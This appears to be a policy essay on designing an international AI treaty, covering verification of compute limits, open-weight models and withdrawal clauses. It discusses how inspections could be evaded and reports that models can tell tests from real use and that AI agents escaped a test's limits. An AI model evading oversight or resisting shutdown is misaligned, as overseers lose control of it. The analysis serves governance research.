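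The American government has more direct power over the companies but has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

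The Commission can impose penalties but has little power over development work in the United States. The people who direct that work signed the accord, but it carries no legal penalty for breaking a promise. If the United States ratified the AI Convention, it could cite the accord as one of its "other appropriate measures", since the explanatory report accepts voluntary ones. Other parties could object that internal controls and audits do not necessarily protect human rights, but they could not force the United States to replace the accord with a law.

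### Are a few companies easier to control?

The accord also supports an argument for an AI treaty. Six executives in one room could commit most of the leading American developers. No government could get such commitments from every organisation that keeps personal data, or from hackers. Data-protection authorities can inspect only a tiny share of the databases in their countries, whereas a regulator could assign a permanent team to each frontier developer. The companies have known addresses, valuable assets and staff who can report wrongdoing, and their largest data centres are hard to hide.

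When only a few firms build the technology, they are easier to find and watch, as this argument holds, but they can be harder to punish. If a data-protection authority shuts down one clinic's database, it hardly affects the national economy. If the American government suspended OpenAI or Google, it could disrupt thousands of businesses, reduce the value of millions of pensions and help Chinese competitors. A government may therefore know which company has broken a rule and still hesitate to act, especially if it sees that company as an asset in a race with another state.

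Concentration therefore makes the consent of the US and Chinese governments both necessary and unusually valuable. If both joined, a treaty could cover most frontier AI development without waiting decades for 80 countries to join. Other countries would benefit little from the small number of companies if those two governments stayed out.

### When the weights are public

The advantage of regulating only a few companies also depends on how long a capability stays with them. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in 2026. Suppose that in January a closed model gains the ability to break into well-defended networks. If the average lag held for that ability, an open-weight model would have it by May. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run that model, and a company or criminal group could remove its safeguards by training it further.

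None of the treaty procedures discussed earlier could respond within four months. The fastest, an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, takes at least six. If a treaty let governments wait until a closed model showed a dangerous ability before setting a limit, the limit could come too late to stop that ability from spreading.

The estimated lag is an average, and the actual lag may be longer for some abilities and shorter for others. Open-weight developers may match the frontier on common tests before they match it on difficult work. The largest models also need expensive equipment, so publishing them does not let everyone run them at home. Four months may still be long enough for software companies to fix weaknesses that a closed model has found, if its developer warns them promptly.

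Training a model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro still takes a large company or a well-funded start-up, so few developers can publish the weights of such a model. A treaty could require them to test a model before they publish it. The three leading open-weight developers in the table are all Chinese, so a treaty that bound every American company could still leave them free to publish untested models. The treaty would also need to apply before publication, because no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

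Once a firm publishes a model, the people to regulate are again scattered across many countries. Some will adapt the model for fraud or hacking, and countries that have joined the Budapest Convention must already make both crimes. Each new country that joins adds police who can investigate people misusing the model, but none of them can withdraw it.

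## Would an AI treaty need verification that the earlier ones did without?

A duty to test AI models before publishing them is useful only if other governments can find out whether the developer ran the tests, and ran them on the right model. Members of the older treaties rarely face a problem like this. They check one another mainly by reading laws and comparing answers to questionnaires.

### How the parties check one another

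The Budapest Convention does not provide for any monitoring, according to *Fight against Cybercrime*, an unofficial guide from europewatchdog.info. The committee of its parties, the T-CY, started assessing members anyway in 2012. In each round, it examines how every party applies a few chosen articles. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessments* (2025) lists four rounds so far, on preserving data, international cooperation, penalties, and the search and seizure of stored data.

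The committee approved the questionnaire for the latest round in November 2022 and gave governments until March 2023 to reply, but some replies arrived in July or later. Each country's representative gathered answers from national authorities, and the committee's bureau, a small steering group, drafted the assessments. The committee adopted its report on 74 parties in December 2024, two years after sending out the questions. It then "encouraged" governments to act on the recommendations and asked them to report progress by 30 June 2026.

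Outsiders can do much of this checking too, because governments publish their laws. The Council of Europe's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2020) cites a survey that found that about 106 countries had offences broadly matching the convention's, but only 82 had largely put specific police powers in place. A statute doesn't show that the police use it, but requests for help provide some evidence, because a prosecutor who needs a partner's help will soon notice if the partner's law doesn't work. Prosecutors in Bosnia and Herzegovina reported at least three cases in which they had used the convention to ask foreign companies to preserve data.

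Convention 108+ would add a more formal review, with each party agreeing to let the committee evaluate whether its measures are effective. de Terwangne (2021), in *Evaluation and review mechanism under Convention 108+*, set out a procedure that the existing committee endorsed. A group of six independent experts would send the government a questionnaire, study its laws and court decisions, and visit the country if the answers left gaps. Campaign groups could also submit evidence. An expert from the country under review would not take part in that review.

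Each party would have one of these reviews every six years, or sooner after a serious incident, an important court ruling or a major change in the law. With 38 parties, the minimum for the treaty to take effect, that means six or seven reviews a year. If a country failed its review, the committee would recommend changes, offer help and set a deadline, after which the experts would check again. None of this has started, because the treaty is four ratifications short. In *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+*, Council of Europe staff propose a general review of all the parties as soon as the treaty takes effect.

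### Why reading the laws was enough

The older treaties require governments to pass laws and apply them. Those laws must be public so that banks can follow the privacy rules and prosecutors can charge people with the offences, which makes a missing law easy to discover. Poor enforcement is harder to see from abroad, but people whose complaints go unanswered can tell journalists, courts and campaign groups.

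Governments also gain little from secretly breaking data-protection and cybercrime treaties. One that leaves hackers unpunished mostly harms its own citizens and annoys its partners, while one that neglects data protection may save some money on inspectors. Neither has much reason to hide the failure, since discovery would probably lead only to a critical report.

Surveillance is the main exception. An intelligence agency that collects personal data illegally may learn something valuable, and the people concerned may never find out. According to de Terwangne, no government would have to give the reviewers classified information. The reviewers would have to rely largely on the country's own independent overseers. The older method of checking is therefore weakest where a government has reason to keep its conduct secret.

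### What governments must report about AI

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also relies on reports. Under Article 24, each party must describe what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors, and must submit its first report within two years of becoming a party. The convention could not take effect before January 2027, so no report is due before 2029.

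ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* criticises the lack of a common reporting template, which leaves much of each report's content to the government writing it. The Conference of the Parties will decide the format, so it could fix this. A good template would cover facts that outsiders could check, such as which public bodies use AI to make decisions about people, how many complaints they received and which systems they withdrew.

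The Conference must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect. The European Union wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If the convention started with five parties including the EU, and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes in the body that reviews the EU's own reports. The Conference does not have to meet on a fixed schedule. Its recommendations will not be binding, although governments are expected to consider them in good faith, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

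Most routine checking will happen within each country. Article 26 requires governments to have oversight bodies that are independent, expert and powerful enough to do the job. Governments can give the work to existing bodies, such as data-protection authorities.

### Two kinds of AI duty

This system suits duties that protect people's rights, such as the duty to tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine. The Council of Europe expects that duty to cover chatbots on government websites, which anyone can visit and check. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an AI system can complain, and an oversight body can ask for the records. A government gains little from breaking these rules secretly.

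A limit on training powerful models differs from the earlier treaties because a government that secretly broke it could gain a military or economic lead, and the evidence would be inside a guarded building. Other states might not notice until someone used the model. A published law against large training runs would not reassure them, because the government could ignore it in a secret programme.

The older reviews would also be too slow. A defective search law will still be in force when the committee reviews it two years later, but a developer could complete eight 90-day training runs in that time. Even an urgent review under Convention 108+ could take about a year if every stage took its full time limit.

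Limits on deployment are easier to check if the model is available to the public, because foreign officials can open an account and test it. But they cannot see what the developer uses internally or sells to an army. A promise to keep humans in control of military AI would be even harder to check, since an officer's decision to approve a machine's recommendation may leave no trace outside the command post.

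Limits of this kind need verification, meaning processes or tools by which one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it.

### Four things to check

Suppose a government declares three large AI data centres and says that all of them comply with a treaty. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, other governments would need to establish four things:

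- the declared models were trained as the government claims
- those models have the properties the treaty requires, such as acceptable safety-test results
- the three data centres have not been doing other, undeclared work
- there is no fourth data centre, and no large collection of chips spread across smaller sites.

A government could satisfy three of these and still be cheating on the fourth.

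Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent "layers" of verification, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed. It builds on work such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Both papers assume that the cheat may be a well-funded, skilled government, which is a much harder case than a careless company.

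The table combines their assessments with some inferences about what each mechanism would miss.

| Mechanism | What it observes | What it can miss | Access required | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Chips at declared sites | Hidden sites, and what the chips are doing | Visits to data centres | Usable now |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Older chips, and chips with stolen keys | Little or no site access | Needs better chip security |
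| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip ran | Work hidden by a back door | Potentially very detailed data | Basic versions exist, but may not stop a state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data moving between chips | Work disguised as something else | Devices inside the cluster | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working | What the work is for | Devices on site | Needs research on interpreting the data |
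| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether the work gives the claimed result | Work that nobody declared | Code, data and models | Needs research and trusted sites |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Whether chips can join a large training run | Small jobs, and training that needs little communication | Physical access, but no code | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure model tests | How a declared model behaves | Abilities the tests fail to reveal | The model, in a protected system | Early versions, but weak against states |
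| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Small or loyal teams | Staff who can speak safely | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything, including hidden sites | Well-guarded programmes | No consent | Already in use |

### Finding the chips

The simplest first step is to count chips. Inspectors would visit a data centre, compare its chips with the government's declaration and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

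One proposal is for inspectors to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors could record chips at the factory and follow them from there. The records would be incomplete until someone also found the chips already in use.

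Trusted servers around the world could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply proves very little, because something other than distance could have caused the delay.

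The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If somebody extracted the key, another device near Frankfurt could reply while the real chip worked in Beijing, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. The method is attractive because a government would reveal only the general area where it keeps its chips.

### What a large training run looks like

An estimate of how many chips inspectors would be looking for can start with a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. That is about the speed of an Nvidia H100, on sale since 2022, when it trains a model at 40 per cent of its peak.

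10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run draws about 45 megawatts.

A site that size is hard to hide completely, but it is small by current standards. xAI's Colossus 2 could power the run with less than 5 per cent of its capacity of about 946 megawatts. If it were full of the same chips and used all of them, it could finish the run in just over four days.

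A cheat could also make the run less conspicuous by spreading it over a year, which would take about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips, which could work together on one large run. Seven such sites would be enough, each drawing only about 7 megawatts. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, which would reduce these figures further.

Power use also doesn't show what the chips are computing. Thousands of chips serving customers can draw as much power as thousands training a model. Training sometimes produces a recognisable pattern in power use, because the chips pause together to exchange results, but an operator can hide it by running filler work during the pauses. A meter is more useful for checking a declaration. If a government says that a building is idle and the meter shows 45 megawatts, the government needs to explain the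 discrepancy.

### Accounting for their time

Power readings are more useful if operators also have to account for how they use their chips. Each operator keeps a register of jobs, and inspectors verify as many as they can, then check how much chip time remains unverified. If it is too little for a forbidden run, they don't need to understand every job.

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors verify 80 per cent of them, about 43 million remain unverified, too few for the 69 million that the run requires. Two such data centres would leave 86 million unverified, which is enough. With ten, inspectors would have to verify about 97 per cent of the total to rule out one hidden run. As a country builds more data centres, the same forbidden run becomes a smaller share of the total and easier to hide.

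To verify a job, inspectors can repeat part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspectors choose some of the intervals at random, start from the earlier copy and check that the declared code and data lead to the later one. If a tenth of the intervals are false and inspectors check 30, their chance of picking at least one false interval is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

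The calculation assumes that the inspectors can recognise a false interval. This is difficult because the same job can give slightly different results each time, and a clever cheat may design code and data to pass the check. The inspectors also need a computer that both governments trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

An operator could also exaggerate how long a legitimate job took. If it declares 100 days for work that the same chips could have done in 80, a fifth of the chip time is free for something else, and the power readings look normal. Baker and colleagues therefore list how to better estimate a job's possible efficiency as an open research problem.

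### Watching or restricting the chips

Verifiers could collect evidence while the chips are running, instead of repeating the work. Security features inside a chip could record the code it runs and where it keeps the model. In principle this gives the clearest view, but governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese officials, for example, might suspect that an American company had left a back door in its design. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs, which experts from both sides could compare with scans of the finished chips.

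An external device avoids some of this difficulty, since both governments can inspect it before it is attached. One group of proposals, called FlexHEGs, would put a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps as something engineers had to design or find.

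A less ambitious approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. If the slow link can send out 10 megabytes a second and each user receives 200 bytes of text a second, it can carry 50,000 conversations. But training a model with a trillion parameters across many such groups normally requires the chips to exchange updates several times a minute. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates is two terabytes, which would take more than two days to send over this link.

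This is one of the more attractive proposals because inspectors could check the cables without learning anything about the company's code. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train with far fewer exchanges, which they are working on for commercial reasons. It also would not cover smaller jobs, such as further training of an existing model.

### Is it the right model?

Some treaties might allow any amount of training if the finished model passed certain tests. Verifiers would then have to make sure the developer had not submitted a safer model for testing than the one it used.

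A protected area inside a chip, running only code that both sides had approved, could let testers evaluate a model without getting a copy of it or showing the developer the test questions in advance. A digital fingerprint could then show whether the model in use had the same weights as the one they tested. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this technology, called Confidential Computing, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined government.

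Even a secure test that everyone can prove was carried out honestly may miss a dangerous ability, because the science of testing AI models is young. Verifiers would also have to watch every copy of the model in use, perhaps by keeping its weights in a few closely guarded data centres.

### Asking the people who know

A secret training run needs engineers, managers and data-centre staff, any of whom may report it. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know about the run, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 64 per cent, but if only ten know, it is 18 per cent. A government can reduce the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest, so a treaty would need safe ways to report and protection for people who use them.

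Interviews could reveal contradictions between what staff say and what the register shows. Baker and colleagues mention better lie-detection technology as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without permission. Their evidence is harder to use in a treaty, since a government that reveals how it knows about a secret data centre may lose its source.

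Several imperfect methods can detect breaches much more reliably when combined. If six independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breach, the chance that all six missed it would be about 1.6 per cent. But the layers would not always fail independently. A device attached to a chip is useless if inspectors don't know the chip exists, so incomplete production records could weaken all three hardware layers at once. If only the three layers based on people still worked, the chance of missing the breach would rise to 12.5 per cent.

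### Secrets worth protecting

Governments and companies have good reasons to dislike such inspections. Even an inspector who only counts chips learns how much computing power a rival has. One who handles code, data or models could leak years of expensive research. Model weights are especially sensitive, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. They would limit it to large-scale use, roughly thousands of AI chips for several months, and analyse sensitive data without revealing it to the other side. If a device could also shut chips down, they would require several parties to approve its use, so that one government could not switch off another's data centres in a crisis.

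These safeguards are more convincing for commercial sites than for military ones. A treaty that exempted military data centres would give governments an obvious place to hide a forbidden run, but one that included them would require governments to admit foreign inspectors or equipment to some of their most secret buildings. On-site devices that report only a few agreed facts might eventually be a compromise, but armies would need a lot of evidence that the devices reported nothing else.

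Scher and Thiergart believe governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon, but say most of the mechanisms need years of research. In the meantime, inspectors can make up for missing technology by getting more access. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on the most intrusive methods, at a time when the United States and China have little trust in each other.

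### Fewer traces than a missile

Another objection is that AI is software, and inspectors can't count software as they count missiles. This is largely true of finished models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government that had promised to delete a model could keep a copy in a safe, and none of the proposed devices would find it.

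Training a model and using one on a very large scale are easier to detect because they need so much hardware. A treaty that limited these activities would give inspectors something physical to check, although the calculations above show how quickly a training run can become small enough to be hard to detect. If better methods cut the compute needed for an ability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 in a few years, inspectors would be looking for about 3,200 of the same chips, which is close to the smallest operation that Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect.

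For the same reason, a treaty limit would be easier to verify before anyone had built the forbidden model. Once it existed, inspectors would also need to know who had copies and whether anyone was using them.

### Agreements without inspectors

Some international agreements, including the two Council of Europe treaties, have lasted without any inspections. Those two lasted because their members gained little from cheating secretly, and others lasted because states could detect a breach from a distance. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space did not provide for inspectors, but its parties could detect such explosions with their own instruments.

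Some AI agreements could also work without verification. Governments have little reason to ignore an AI incident warning system that protects them too, and other countries would notice if a developer released a banned model to the public. A secret training run fits neither case, because it could be valuable and outsiders might not see it.

A government that feared its own AI might keep to a limit without inspection, but its rivals would still want to check. Weak verification may be enough if the temptation to cheat is small. A government also doesn't need to be sure of catching every breach, if it would learn of a serious one in time to respond.

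Scher and Thiergart mention that if export controls and strong security kept frontier AI in the United States, the American government could regulate it without a treaty, at least for a while. This approach looks less promising now that Chinese open-weight models are so close behind the frontier.

Verification also needs preparation long before governments agree on a limit. Companies and government AI institutes could try out power sensors, secure tests and network taps in voluntary pilot projects, and invite experts to try to defeat them. Baker and colleagues recommend both the pilots and the expert attacks. Tracking chips is more urgent, because factories keep producing them and inspectors would later have to find every chip that left the factory without a record.

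## What changes if one breach could be catastrophic?

The more harm a missed breach could do, the better verification must be. Under the data-protection and cybercrime treaties, the harm is usually limited. If one party lets a hacker go free, or a clinic leaks its patients' records, people suffer, sometimes badly, but the other parties can go on helping one another. Nobody expected either treaty to end hacking or data leaks. A treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe would need much better verification, because a single missed breach could lead to the catastrophe.

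### Acting after the harm

The Budapest Convention applies mostly after a crime has been committed. In one Italian case, police arrested a 24-year-old accused of repeatedly hacking the justice ministry's servers and almost fifty prosecutors' accounts. He allegedly copied files and followed the investigation into himself until investigators resorted to handwritten notes. If a court convicts him, the system that the convention supports will have worked, even though the files had already leaked.

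Convention 108 applies earlier, because it requires whoever holds personal data to protect it before anything goes wrong. But its remedies, such as correcting a false record, also come afterwards. They depend on the damage being limited and on working institutions remaining to deal with it.

Prosecution can also deter people who expect to get caught, but this works poorly on computer networks. In 2024 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not attribute 34 per cent of threats to any person, company or group. Governments shelter some of the best-funded attackers, who often work for them. Police also tend to treat a small case of illegal access as less urgent than a large fraud, even though the illegal access may be the first sign of a serious attack.

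The EU has responded with rules that apply before an attack. It gave its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a permanent mandate, set security requirements for products with digital components and proposed security certificates for products and services. It also imposes sanctions on people it holds responsible for attacks, without waiting for a trial. The EU also wanted uniform rules across its single market, and it still uses criminal law. But the change suggests that prosecution after an attack was not enough even for cybercrime, the Budapest Convention's own field.

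The EU's newer rules can also be useful even if they sometimes fail. For example, a security standard for home routers is worthwhile if it prevents half of the break-ins, but a rule against an irreversible catastrophe would have to work every time.

### Sums and weakest links

The economist Scott Barrett explains the difference in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Each country is therefore tempted to let others provide it.

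For some public goods, only the sum of everyone's efforts matters. Cutting a tonne of greenhouse gas has the same effect in any country. Fighting cybercrime is similar, because each country that prosecutes its hackers makes the others a little safer. Other goods depend on the weakest participant. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could spread again to the rest.

Suppose that ten states could build a dangerous kind of AI, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a treaty that forbids it. On average, 9.5 of them comply. If the benefit depended on the sum of their efforts, the treaty would achieve 95 per cent of it. But if a single breach could cause a catastrophe, all ten must comply. If their decisions are independent, the chance of that is:

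0.95^10 ≈ 60%

For a 95 per cent chance that all ten comply, each state would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

In practice the states' decisions would affect one another, because a state that suspects a rival of cheating is more likely to cheat too. If all ten states always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 95 per cent, and if no two ever cheated together, it would be 50 per cent. Inspections that stopped half of all breaches in time would raise the 60 per cent figure to 78 per cent.

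The number of capable states matters as much as their reliability. If each state has the same 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 90 per cent with two states but only 36 per cent with twenty. The leading developers are currently in two countries. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more states will be able to reach it, so a limit would be easier to maintain if governments agreed on it early.

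Weakest-link goods are not always hard to supply. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox also had a strong reason to eliminate it, because every country could then stop vaccinating, but the campaign still nearly failed.

A limit on AI could create the opposite incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gains most from racing when every other state holds back. Barrett's later book, *Why cooperate?* (2007), puts goods of this kind in a separate category, "mutual restraint". AI Impacts (2016), a research group that has applied his categories to AI, gives the example of nuclear non-proliferation, which requires countries to refrain from something many of them have strong reasons to do. States would be similarly tempted to break a limit on dangerous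 AI, and, as with smallpox eradication, one state's failure could defeat the whole effort.

Some parts of AI safety are much easier to share. Barrett's third kind of good needs only one successful supplier, as when Americans developed the polio vaccines that the whole world now uses. A reliable method of controlling AI could spread in the same way. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may still invest too little in such research, because they pay for it while everyone benefits. Governments may also hesitate to publish a safety method that would help a rival build more capable models.

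### States that stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so Barrett considers treaties a poor tool for weakest-link goods. When the World Health Organization's assembly adopts regulations, however, they bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them. This helps with governments that are slow to act, but any government can still opt out.

AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* reproduces Barrett's table of suitable institutions, which also lists UN Security Council resolutions for weakest-link goods. The Council can bind states that never agreed to a rule. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, can each veto its resolutions, so it could impose a limit only on other countries.

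Countries without a frontier developer matter less to a treaty limiting frontier AI, at least for now. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that the world can reduce climate change without Monaco, which emits very little. But Monaco would matter to an AI treaty if a developer moved there to escape the limits. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution, where strict rules in one group of countries raise costs for their industries and shift production to other countries.

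Partial membership is therefore useful only if it covers the states that could cause the catastrophe and prevents the activity from moving elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards against AI might fail, argues that countries do not need identical rules but do need to watch for the gaps that open when companies develop a system in one country and use it in another. If nine of the ten states in the example complied fully and the tenth stayed out and raced ahead, the treaty would not prevent the catastrophe, though it might delay it if the tenth state relied on the others for chips or skilled staff.

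It is also hard to punish a state that stays out or cheats. Barrett argues that two countries sharing a lake can enforce an agreement by each threatening to pollute if the other does. In larger groups this threat is less credible, because carrying it out also hurts the members who kept their word. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, other countries implemented it anyway. An agreement between only the United States and China would be more like the two-country case, but if both governments believed that racing to develop AI could cause a catastrophe, each would increase the danger to itself by carrying out a threat to race.

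Governments that do not trust one another to prevent a disaster may prepare for it instead. Barrett expects that a country that cannot rely on its neighbours' precautions against bioterrorism will probably spend less on prevention and more on stockpiling vaccines. For AI, the equivalent would be to protect hospitals and power grids against automated attacks. That makes sense with or without a treaty, as long as a country could survive the harm.

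### How strong is the evidence?

All of this matters only if a single breach could be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence. More than 100 experts from many countries contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

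A catastrophe could take several forms, including an engineered pandemic. The form most specific to AI is loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

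According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the review found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. These findings date from February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in showed that AI agents could escape the limits of a leading company's test, but not that they could keep people from regaining control.

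*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest sceptical case, and it accepts that AI will be powerful and will cause accidents. Both also contributed to the international review. They distinguish what a model can do from the power people give it. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and can limit an AI system's permissions, monitor it and switch it off. Defenders can use AI too, not just attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to make society more resilient, and they warn that confining AI to a few developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

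If they are right, AI failures will look much like cybercrime, with many separate harms that institutions can survive and learn from. The older treaties would then be a better model than this section has suggested. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides, because the safeguards failed but the damage was limited. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there are no past examples to settle the question.

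*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal study, concludes that states already have an international duty to address catastrophic risk from AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse inaction against a grave danger. The principle is a good reason to prepare early, but it helps less in deciding how strict limits on AI should be, because strict limits could also delay medicines and other benefits, and the size of that loss is uncertain too.

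The case for near-perfect compliance therefore depends on how likely a breach is to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, ten states each had a 5 per cent chance of breaking the treaty. If one breach in ten led to catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 4.9 per cent, which few governments would knowingly accept. If only one breach in a thousand did, the chance would be about 0.05 per cent. Some governments would still want a treaty at that level of risk, but they would have less reason to accept foreign inspectors or give up much economic growth for it.

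### Leaving the treaty

A capable state that lawfully leaves a weakest-link treaty may do as much damage as one that cheats. Article 35 of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lets any party leave at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a state whose notice arrives on 2 January is out on 1 May. The Budapest Convention has the same rule, and Convention 108 has a six-month wait.

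An easy exit suits these treaties. If a country left the Budapest Convention, the other 80 parties could still help one another, and the country's own cybercrime laws would stay in force until it repealed them. Governments may also be more willing to join if they know they can leave.

If a treaty limited dangerous AI, the departure of any capable state would put the whole agreement at risk. If each of ten members had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, there would be only a 36 per cent chance that all ten were still members after five years. Elections add to the problem because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes, new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of the cooperation their predecessors agreed to.

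*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper, examines when governments should relax a limit on frontier AI. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, while some less capable states stay outside the agreement. In this scenario, the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, so a party that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

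Finke looks for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties, but none of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a single state can leave. Finke then compares several ways to decide when to raise the cap.

| When the cap would rise | Attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed period | Everyone knows the date | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it ends |
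| When experts agree that AI is safe enough | Addresses the actual risk | Governments may not accept the experts' judgement |
| After a period without AI incidents | Easy to check | Weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone could stage an incident |
| Once a joint global AI project exists | Reduces competition between companies | Requires perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| On conditions that a new organisation drafts later | Gives governments time to learn | They may never agree on the conditions |

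Finke recommends combining the first and last options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted the cap to end would therefore have some power, since it could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

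A party could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The parties need to be free of the cap before that state can overtake them.

The cap in this scenario is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company has already built a frontier facility in about four. If a party gave notice of withdrawal when an outsider began building a data centre, a four-month notice period would end at about the time the data centre opened. With a longer period, the party could still be bound while the outsider trained its model. Four months is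 fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

The acceptable notice period depends on how much warning the parties get. If they could see the outsider buying chips a year in advance, they could accept a longer notice period. If construction became faster, or a smaller data centre were enough, even four months would be too long.

The notice period protects the parties from an outsider more than from one another. A party could spend the four months assembling chips, data and staff, then start training as soon as the period ended. Its rivals would know this and could give notice the next day, so the limit might collapse in little more than four months. Finke would require a party to cite extraordinary events, but does not say what the others should do if they are unconvinced.

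Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That would make it harder for a new government to undo the agreement, but a government that changed its mind might then break the treaty. Finke accepts that states are more likely to cheat when an agreement leaves them too little freedom. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks the sudden rise of an outsider might qualify.

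### Harms that already exist

Another objection is that planning for catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that hypothetical dangers were distracting governments from present ones, such as worker exploitation and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted rules that made companies open about their systems and accountable for the results.

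The AI Convention is much better suited to addressing harms that can be remedied afterwards than to enforcing a limit on frontier models. Its preamble lists discrimination and unlawful surveillance among its concerns. Article 9 requires governments to ensure accountability for adverse impacts on human rights, and Article 14 requires an effective way for those affected to complain. If a welfare office's software wrongly stops a family's payments, a remedy can restore the money, so the convention can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every error.

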